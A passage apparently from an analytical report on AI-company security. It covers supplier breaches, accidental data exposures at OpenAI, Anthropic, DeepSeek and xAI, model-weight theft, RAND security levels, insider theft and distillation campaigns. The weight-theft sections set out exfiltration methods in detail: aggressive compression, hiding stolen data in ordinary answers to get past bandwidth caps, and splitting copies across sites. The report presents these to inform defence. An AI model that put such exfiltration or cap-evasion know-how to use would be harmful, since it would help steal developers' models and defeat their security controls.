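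That makes the supplier an attractive target. A thief who wanted training secrets from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could try to breach one three-year-old start-up instead of three companies with well-funded security teams. The supplier also has less reason than the secrets' owners to spend heavily on protecting them, because it bears only part of the loss if they leak.

Attacks through analytics firms and software libraries spread the damage even more widely. Mixpanel says it has more than 11,000 corporate customers, and the November attack affected several of them. The TanStack attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an intrusion limited to the company's GitHub environment. In the largest precedent Nolan cites, which is from outside AI, a criminal gang exploited a flaw in the file-transfer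 tool MOVEit in 2023 and breached hundreds of organisations that held data on nearly 100 million people.

The theft from Mercor put Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic at risk despite their different legal forms, and a customer's public purpose does not bind suppliers such as Mercor.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic. Anthropic also investigated. Meta may have needed Mercor less than the others did, or had more sensitive material there. Nobody outside the companies can compare these factors, so the difference in their responses doesn't show that an ordinary company takes security more seriously than one under nonprofit control.

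### What contracts, audits and smaller transfers can do

A contract can require a supplier to meet a security standard, report an intrusion within a set number of days and pay for damage. These terms give the supplier a reason to take care. But a start-up may not have enough money to compensate several of the world's most valuable companies at once, and no payment can make a training method secret again. People whose records are stolen usually have no say in the contract. A company that downloads free software often has only a licence, in which the developers promise nothing.

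Audits can find careless practices before an attacker does. However, auditors check a supplier's systems only at particular times, so they can miss a fast attack. A hacker needed less than an hour to spread malicious code through LiteLLM. A certificate is also unreliable if the checks behind it are poor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* repeats an allegation that LiteLLM had fake security credentials from Delve, a compliance start-up, and blames those credentials for the breach. LiteLLM has since switched to another certification provider, according to Infinity Compliance.

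LiteLLM's own explanation suggests that the hackers got in through a compromised PyPI account. Even if the allegation is true, a worthless certificate would not have given them access to that account. At most, it could have led LiteLLM's users to believe that someone had checked how well its developers protected their accounts.

Sending suppliers less data is more dependable, because thieves can't steal data from a supplier that never had it. The Mixpanel theft would have been far worse if OpenAI had sent conversations to Mixpanel. It could also have been milder if OpenAI had withheld names and email addresses, since a company can usually count visits to a web page by giving each visitor a random number.

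This approach is limited because some suppliers need sensitive material to do their jobs. Mercor's experts have to see what the customer wants in order to write and grade training examples, and a contractor needs access to an unreleased model to evaluate it. An AI company could do more of this work itself, but it would then hold the workers' passports and interview recordings on its own systems, which attackers also target.

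### "Not a breach of OpenAI's systems"

OpenAI wrote in its announcement about Mixpanel, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." As far as anyone knows, that is true. The attacker entered Mixpanel's computers, and OpenAI found no sign of any effect beyond them. This also means customers don't need to change their passwords or replace their API keys.

But an affected user can fairly answer that she gave her email address to OpenAI, which chose Mixpanel and decided what to send it. She may never have heard of Mixpanel until she learned that it had lost her details. She cares that a stranger has data she entrusted to OpenAI, and a fraudster can use her address equally well whichever company it was stolen from. OpenAI seems to have accepted some responsibility, since it notified users itself and said that it holds its suppliers accountable for security.

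Anthropic similarly said of Mythos that there was no indication the activity had gone beyond a supplier's environment. This was less reassuring than OpenAI's statement, because Anthropic was trying to restrict access to the model, and the supplier's environment was enough to gain that access.

OpenAI could not have used the same sentence about TanStack, because the malicious code ran on its own employees' devices. In an FAQ, it answered "No" to whether the attack had compromised its products or user data, then added that it had found no evidence of this. The second statement is weaker because its value depends on how good the company's records are. OpenAI brought in an outside forensics firm, which makes the statement more credible than an internal check alone would.

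## Data exposed by the companies' own mistakes

AI companies have also exposed data without being attacked, through a bug, a wrong setting or a file left in the wrong package. An accidental exposure can do as much harm as a theft, but it should be easier to prevent because the company doesn't have to outwit an attacker.

### Other people's data in ChatGPT

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took the service offline. Later that week, OpenAI said publicly that some users might also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. Its engineers had found on further investigation that the same bug might have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window.

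The bug was in redis-py, a free software library. ChatGPT keeps information about its users in a cache, a fast temporary store, so it doesn't have to search its main database for every request. The library sends requests to the cache over a pool of shared connections. Each connection returns answers in the same order as the requests, and is then reused for somebody else.

Suppose Anna asks for her subscription page, then closes it after her request has gone to the cache but before the answer comes back. The answer still arrives and stays queued on the connection. When Ben's request goes out next on the same connection, the library returns the first answer in the queue, which is Anna's. Usually Ben has asked for a different kind of data, so he gets an error message. But if he has also asked for a subscription page, Anna's data looks like a valid answer, and her name and address appear on his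 screen.

This became a serious problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when a server change at OpenAI caused a spike in cancelled requests. Until 10 a.m., a subscriber who opened the subscription page might have seen another person's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and last four card digits. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. Full card numbers never appeared. OpenAI believes very few people's details reached a stranger, which is plausible because the stranger had to open that page or one of those emails during the window. It could not rule out a few earlier cases.

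OpenAI sent redis-py's developers a patch, contacted the affected subscribers and improved its logging. It also added a check that data returned from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it. That was probably the most useful change, because it protects users from similar bugs that nobody has found yet. Checking that its copy of redis-py was genuine would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with the library. In the LiteLLM and TanStack incidents, by contrast, the harm came from attackers' tampering.

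### An open database at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became widely known in January 2025, when its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's best at a much lower cost. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, examined DeepSeek's security and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

Wiz reported that its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. They then checked for network ports (numbered entry points to a server) other than the two that ordinary web pages use, and found two that led to the exposed database. They could type commands into it from a browser. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

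The database accepted any command, so an intruder could have done more than read the chats. Depending on DeepSeek's settings, they might also have copied passwords and files from the server. The researchers inferred this risk but didn't test it, for ethical reasons. Wiz sells protection against such errors and so had a reason to publicise this one, but it described the flaw in enough detail for other specialists to judge.

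DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. The log entries began on 6 January and Wiz published its findings later that month, so the chats were at most a few weeks old. We can't tell from these dates how long the database was open, since DeepSeek could have exposed it at any time before Wiz found it. We also don't know whether anyone else accessed it first.

Companies still leave storage open by mistake. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) described a case at 302.ai, a smaller AI service. The news outlet Cybernews had found 17.6 million exposed files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, though nobody confirmed that a malicious visitor had taken any.

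### Anthropic's unpublished files

Anthropic published its website with an outside supplier's content management system (software for storing and publishing web pages). The system made every image, PDF or draft that staff uploaded public unless they marked it private. Unpublished files did not appear on the website, but anyone who knew how to request them from the system could get them without logging in (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*).

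In March 2026 nearly 3,000 unpublished files were available in this way. Many were old banners and logos, but others were more sensitive, such as details of a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The files also included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

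*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found the material separately. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on 26 March, and the company cut off public access that day. It is unclear how long the files had been open.

Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said the files were early drafts that involved no customer data or core systems. That description fits most of the files. Anthropic mainly lost control over when the public learned about Mythos. Within a month, outsiders were using Mythos without permission, but they had gained access by another route.

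But "human error" explains little when the system publishes any file that people forget to make private. If the files had been private by default, the same mistake would have left a picture missing from a blog post, and a colleague would soon have noticed. Errors like Anthropic's are also becoming easier for outsiders to find. Nolan points out that AI coding tools, including Anthropic's own, can search large sets of files for naming patterns that a person might miss.

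### The source code of Claude Code

Five days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code. Customers could install the program from npm, the public library that also carried the malicious TanStack packages. Companies that keep their code secret usually publish only a compressed version, which computers can run but people struggle to read. Engineers also keep a source map, a file that links the compressed version to the original, to trace faults. Anthropic included the source map in version 2.1.88.

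The map pointed to an archive of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage, which did not require a login either, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days*. Requiring one might have limited the effects of the first mistake. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed the file at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March and posted a link on X.

The exposure probably lasted hours rather than days. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March and says Anthropic removed the package promptly, but by then developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times. Anthropic sent copyright takedown notices, but these could not recover the code.

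The release contained about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files, but no model weights. Anthropic said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Most of what leaked was the "harness", the software that tells the model how to use other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. Competitors could study it, along with 44 switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released. One of these features lets Claude Code keep working while its user is away. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports Paz's warning that the code might also help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards, which would put other people at risk as well as Anthropic's business.

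Anthropic called the episode "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". A developer who blogs as AkitaOnRails (2026) replied that this was technically true but that the result was the same.

Anthropic's distinction is useful to customers. Nobody had broken in, so there was no intruder to remove and no reason to suspect that other systems were affected. But the incident was still a breach if that means outsiders seeing confidential data without authorisation. Although Anthropic put the file online itself, its takedown notices make it hard to argue that it had authorised people to copy the code.

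The "human error" half of the statement is weaker, because Anthropic had made almost the same mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code also exposed its source code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a better explanation, which is quoted in the title of ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*. He blamed the process rather than any individual, and said his team had improved the automation and would improve it further.

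Paz suspected that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this to Nolan. The denial is not very comforting, because if it is true, the normal safeguards let through the same kind of file that had caused trouble thirteen months earlier.

### Shared chats in search results

Most chatbots have a "share" button. When a user presses it, the company puts a copy of the conversation at a separate web address, which the user can send to others. Anyone with the address can open the copy. If a search engine finds the address, it may list the conversation in its results, where strangers can find it.

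OpenAI let users tick a box to make a shared chat discoverable by search engines. In the summer of 2025, the magazine Fast Company found thousands of these chats on Google, some with details that could identify the users, as Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* reported. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked to get the chats out of search results. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the option had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things", according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025).

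xAI seems to have given its users less choice. It automatically published the links to shared Grok chats on its website, and search engines listed more than 370,000 of them, Fortune (2025) found. They included medical and psychological questions and at least one password.

Anthropic has said that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats and that it blocks the programs they use to collect pages. It told Forbes in 2025 that Claude chats appeared in search results only because users had posted the links publicly, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. Claude chats turned up in search results again in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared chats, some of which reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private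 conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*).

ChatGPT's cache bug made the software do something nobody at OpenAI intended, and engineers could fix it without changing the product. A share button can expose private data even when it works as designed, if users misunderstand what it does. TechSpot noted that Anthropic told Claude users "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat, but did not clearly warn them about search engines. Many people would take those words to mean only the people they sent the link to. To prevent that misunderstanding, the company has to change the wording or the feature.

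Anthropic answered that nobody can guess the links and that users decide whether to share them. Both points are true, and no company can stop a user from posting a link on a public forum. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unimpressed, and in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* he summed up the company's position as "it's not their problem". OpenAI's experience supports him. Its users had ticked a box specifically about search engines, which is clearer consent than Claude's users gave, and OpenAI still decided that too many were sharing by accident.

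Removing the chats from Google only partly solved the problem. Nolan found that many of the links still worked for anyone who had them. *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that by that Monday afternoon Axios could no longer find conversations on Google, but could still find documents and small apps that people had made with Claude, including business plans. It also notes that in June 2025 Meta's users posted conversations with its chatbots to a public feed, seemingly by accident.

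xAI had a similar problem with apps in November 2026, by which time news reports called the company SpaceXSI. The security firm Claroc tested the web addresses of apps that people had built with Grok Build, its coding tool. Of 37,571 apps still online, 35,578 opened without a login, according to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most were harmless things like games and calculators, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 held private data, including patients' test results, firefighters' shifts and employees' passwords. Staff at SpaceXSI and its sister company X had made 24 of the open apps. One contained a map of sales territories with 594 customer accounts.

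The apps' addresses contained random characters, but services that record internet address look-ups can reveal them. When Claroc's researchers published an app from a test account, the sharing setting defaulted to "anyone with the link". SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its own employees' accounts default to "only me". If that is right, some employees must have changed the setting, perhaps without understanding what it did. The 24 staff apps came down after Claroc reported them on 8 and 9 November, but SpaceXSI has not announced what it did about its customers' apps.

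*A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) attributed the leak to a flaw, while the company said the product was working as intended. If the company is right, engineers who look for a bug might find none.

### Unsafe defaults and missing checks

Anthropic's website files and the Grok Build apps became public partly because someone accepted a default. An earlier unsafe default in Grok Build came to light in July 2026. Running the tool in a folder could upload everything in it to xAI's cloud storage. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports that one user said the tool had uploaded his password manager's database, documents and photos. Elon Musk promised to delete the data, and xAI disabled the uploads. Nobody has shown that anyone outside xAI saw the uploaded files.

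The cache bug and the Claude Code release had less to do with defaults than with the lack of a second check. A short program could have blocked the release of any package that contained a source map. Automated checks could also catch some mistakes by individual employees. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in May that an xAI employee had left an access key in public code, which gave outsiders a way to use the company's private models. Regularly searching public code for such keys takes much less work than responding after an outsider finds one.

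The evidence that missing checks caused these exposures is much stronger than the evidence that haste did, though haste may have contributed. Cherny blamed a manual step, OpenAI described an unexpected interaction between its server and a library, and none of the companies mentioned a deadline when explaining what happened. However, AI companies do face pressure to release quickly, and Wiz argues that companies overlook security when they adopt AI quickly.

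Outsiders found most of these exposures, which suggests that the companies were not checking what outsiders could access. The pattern may be misleading, though, because a company that finds an open database first can close it without telling anyone.

The companies had different legal forms. OpenAI was under nonprofit control at the time of the cache bug, Anthropic was a public benefit corporation that had not yet listed its shares, DeepSeek was a private Chinese company, and xAI belonged to a listed group by the time of the Grok Build exposures. In late 2025, Apple, an ordinary listed company with decades of experience in keeping products secret, made a mistake much like Anthropic's. According to Nolan, it launched a redesigned App Store website with debugging files that let anyone read the site's code.

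These cases are too few to rank legal structures by risk. Anthropic accidentally exposed data twice in one week, but nobody outside the companies knows how many releases each company made that year or how many similar errors it caught in time.

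## Theft of model weights

When Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, no model weights leaked with it. A leak of weights would have been much worse. Weights are also hard to protect, because a developer earns money from a model mainly by loading it onto machines that process requests from the public.

### Why weights are hard to guard

During training, a model's weights keep changing and stay in a few closely managed groups of computers. When the developer starts selling access, it copies the finished weights onto many more machines, often in data centres that other companies own. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the developer then controls the software but not the hardware. The chips need the weights for every answer, so the weights stay in the chips' memory while the service runs. An intruder can therefore copy them in parts on different days.

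Encryption only partly protects model weights, because a chip must use the unencrypted weights to calculate an answer. Confidential computing isolates a program and its data so that even the machine's owner can't easily read them. But according to Jain and colleagues, it slows responses by roughly 10% to 20%, and most AI services run without it. Even with it, the weights are unencrypted in the chip's memory, where someone who can tamper with the hardware might read them.

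Jain and colleagues built software that scatters the weights around a chip's memory, making them hard to reassemble from a copy of the raw contents. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and their software does not stop an intruder who controls the machine's operating system. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights as the eighth.

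Some employees also need access to the weights to train, test, install and repair the model. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected developers to confine the weights to data centres. A developer can let its researchers experiment on a model without letting them download it, but it still has to trust whoever runs the system they use.

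A spy who can't steal model weights over the network can try to get them through the developer's staff. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, along with tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-ins. The developer has to protect every copy of the weights against all of these methods, because a thief needs only one successful attempt.

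### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 for RAND, a nonprofit research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that the defences should usually stop.

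| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
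| SL5 | A top state agency on one of its highest priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 is a large step for a company because SL3 defences have to work against people who already have a login. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, requiring only that defences could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions.

Attackers may already be able to do more on these budgets than the security levels assume. The Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's code used 72 hours and $3,000 of Claude use, so they resembled the SL2 attacker, although they were a team of three with months of preparation and did not reach any weights. If AI tools let a small team do what once took a larger one, a developer needs better defences to stay at the same level.

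Several groups are adding to the scale, though nobody has replaced it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts it to research secrets. It describes 44 attack routes and defines five levels of its own. These secrets are harder to isolate than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give one away in a short conversation.

The other additions aim to turn the levels into instructions for builders. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The SL5 Task Force has since drafted one for the top level, starting with things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, held a workshop whose agenda listed talks on this draft, a RAND standard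 for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres (NIST, 2026). A developer that wants to reach SL5 in a few years has to make some decisions about buildings and hardware now, before it knows whether its models will need that much protection.

### What the companies commit to

Developers write safety frameworks that set out how they promise to manage severe risks as their models improve. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds and specify the security a model needs once it crosses one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34% overall, and the median was 18%.

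The table shows what they found about security at the five developers.

| Developer | What its framework offered | What the graders found missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Detailed measures and independent audits for models of "High" capability | Detail for the more dangerous "Critical" models; any statement of how much security is enough |
| Anthropic | Detailed measures in six areas for its second safety level; planned independent audits | Specific measures for the third level; any security threshold for the fourth |
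| Google DeepMind | A RAND security level for each dangerous capability, with reasons | Proof in advance that its measures would reach those levels |
| Meta | Access for only a small number of experts to its most dangerous models | Nearly all detail about the measures themselves |
| xAI | A statement that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" | Any description of those standards |

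Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest for an outsider to check, because RAND has published what each security level involves. OpenAI described many measures but would not say what they had to achieve, so an auditor could confirm that they were in place but not whether they were sufficient.

OpenAI and Anthropic also left themselves room to lower their safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it might do so if another developer built an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, because its own model would then add little to the risk. That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for misuse by customers. But it is also convenient for a company that wants to spend less, and if every developer adopted it, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

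On the security measures alone, Amazon scored 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI 0%. Anthropic and OpenAI's lead over Meta and xAI is only weak evidence that a formal public purpose helps, because Amazon and Microsoft are ordinary listed companies and scored higher still. Those two have sold secure computing to businesses for years, which probably explains their scores better than their legal form does.

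Stelling and colleagues graded the documents as they stood in 2025, and developers revise them often. The grades measured whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. A developer with excellent security could score badly because it chose not to describe its defences to attackers. xAI's zero therefore reflects a failure to make commitments that outsiders could hold it to, and doesn't show that it had no security.

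### How far a thief could compress a model

The size of model weights helps protect them from theft, because large files are hard to copy unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) examines how much of that protection a thief could remove by compressing the weights.

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, often by cutting each weight from the usual 16 bits to eight or four. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights much further, steal the degraded model and repair it later with extra training.

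The researchers divided each layer's weights into small groups and drew up a list of typical groups, called a codebook. They replaced each group with the position of its closest match in the codebook, which takes far fewer bits than the weights. They then compressed the remaining errors the same way, up to four times. To recover the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the codebooks and trained the model further on ordinary text.

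They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | Score after recovery | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
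| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. A model compressed to the same size with a leading conventional method scored 23.5, no better than guessing. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same extra training, so the recovered model's knowledge must have come from the stolen weights and not from the extra training.

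The results for the larger model, with seven billion weights, are much less alarming, because it lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. The researchers repaired it with only a twentieth as much text, so it is unclear whether its size or the shorter repair caused the loss. A thief with enough computing power could run a longer repair.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test whether the model could still answer questions. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, which may have a trillion weights or more. A thief would also have less room to compress a model that its developer already stores at eight or four bits per weight. Defenders can sensibly plan for sixteen-fold compression, but the study does not establish that figure for the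 models most worth stealing.

### How long the copying takes

The time a thief needs follows from a short formula:

time = file size ÷ (compression × bandwidth)

Copying one terabyte at 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections, takes just over nine days. If the thief first makes the file 16 times smaller, copying it takes about 14 hours. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, so these times double to about 18 days and 28 hours.

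A data centre's normal connection, at 10 gigabits a second, can send out a terabyte of uncompressed data in about 13 minutes. No security team can count on noticing and stopping a theft in that time. A developer can stretch this to days by capping how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. If a thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the cap must be 16 times tighter for the theft to still take nine days.

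A tight cap is practical because text takes little bandwidth. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages a day, or about 240,000 bits. A 10-megabit-per-second connection could serve 3.6 million such users if they spread their use evenly over the day. Real use is uneven, so the cap would need to allow some spare capacity for busy hours.

A thief might get around a cap by hiding data in ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues modelled an intruder who has taken over a server and controls 200,000 fake customer accounts. The intruder hides a piece of the model in each answer, using a tenth of the data sent. At ten pages per account per day, stealing a 1.8-trillion-weight model would take about 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, but 32-fold compression would cut that to about 188 days. If the developer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the thief each day, compression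 would raise the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%.

That calculation makes several assumptions that favour the thief. The small test model had already lost eight points at 28-fold compression, and 200,000 accounts would be hard to run unnoticed. The chance of detection is a guess, and Brown and colleagues did not account for it rising as the thief becomes more active.

Pictures and video matter more than any of these assumptions. If each account also received one image a day, a thief could get the uncompressed model out in about 118 days and the compressed one in under four. With half an hour of video per account a day, even the uncompressed model would take less than four hours. A developer that sells video from the same machines that hold its language model therefore makes much faster theft possible. Brown and colleagues suggest that the language model's machines send out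 only text, which other machines would turn into sound or pictures.

A software cap on outgoing data fails if an intruder can change the software. *Security Architecture*, part of the draft SL5 standard, calls for a physical limit on the connections around the weights, which would hold even if other defences failed. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data. A cap does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. Because every copy of a model is the same, an intruder with access to ten separately capped sites could also take a tenth of the file from each.

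Brown and colleagues tested three other defences. One was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%. Another was to rearrange the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A capable thief could easily reverse this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

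The third defence was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second per layer, and it survived further training, but the researchers did not test it against a thief who tried to remove it. A developer can use a watermark to identify which data centre to investigate after a theft and to help prove in court that a model is its own, but not to prevent the theft.

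### Weights that spread without a break-in

No public report confirms that an outsider has copied a frontier model's weights from its developer's own systems. The best-known leak happened after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders.

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. The largest model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not reach the people who had already downloaded one.

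Someone with approved access most likely passed the files on, as Meta had not suffered a break-in. Meta had no technical means of preventing this once the files were on other people's computers. It kept giving researchers access, and in July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The leak therefore did less damage than the theft of a model that its developer meant to keep private, though it shows how quickly one leaked copy can lead to thousands more.

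The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a model that resembled its own appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark. Like Meta, Mistral had let the weights leave its own machines, so a cap on its outgoing traffic would not have protected them.

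### The Google engineer

The most thoroughly documented theft from a frontier AI developer was of confidential documents rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival could use these secrets to learn how to build the machines that train a model, but would still have to train the model itself.

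While still employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he would copy and adapt Google's designs to build a supercomputer for AI. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. As plain text, two thousand pages would take about five seconds to send over a 10-megabit connection. A bandwidth cap that delays the theft of weights for days would therefore not have slowed him.

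In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

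Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

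If the judge's description is right, the case should worry Google more than a brilliant operation would have, because a disorganised employee copied documents for about eleven months and kept his job for most of a year afterwards. Google is part of an ordinary listed company with a large security staff and strong commercial reasons to protect its chips. A more patient insider, or one advised by a state agency, would presumably have been harder to catch.

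### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities but not its weights, are much better documented than weight theft. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

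OpenAI made a similar complaint, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three Anthropic had already named. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies also said the Chinese government was likely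 aware of this. The accusers are the Chinese companies' competitors and a rival government, but only those competitors, as the models' providers, have the account records.

The campaigns hit all the developers in this comparison, whatever their legal form, except Meta, whose models MeriTalk's report does not mention. Meta had already released the weights of many of its models, so rivals had less need to copy them from their answers.

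Brown and colleagues note that models trained by distillation usually perform significantly worse than the original. But distillation is more attractive than theft in other respects, not least because a rival can open new accounts when the provider closes the old ones. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help much here either, because a billion tokens of English text is only about four gigabytes and leaves the data centre as ordinary answers to paying customers.

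### What the lack of confirmed thefts means

The public record may be a poor guide to how often model weights are stolen. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never notice. Even if it does, it may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year about the theft from its staff forum. A state agency that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it in secret.

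The opposing view is that weights are harder to steal than people fear. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and because copying one covertly is difficult. The compression study only partly weakens this argument, because a thief who can shrink the file 16-fold still has to get into the right machines first, stay unnoticed and then find computers powerful enough to run the model.

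The distillation campaigns are some evidence for this view. A company that already had Claude's weights would have had much less reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax probably did not have them at the time. An intelligence service might have had the weights without sharing them with commercial developers, but it would have given up much of their value.

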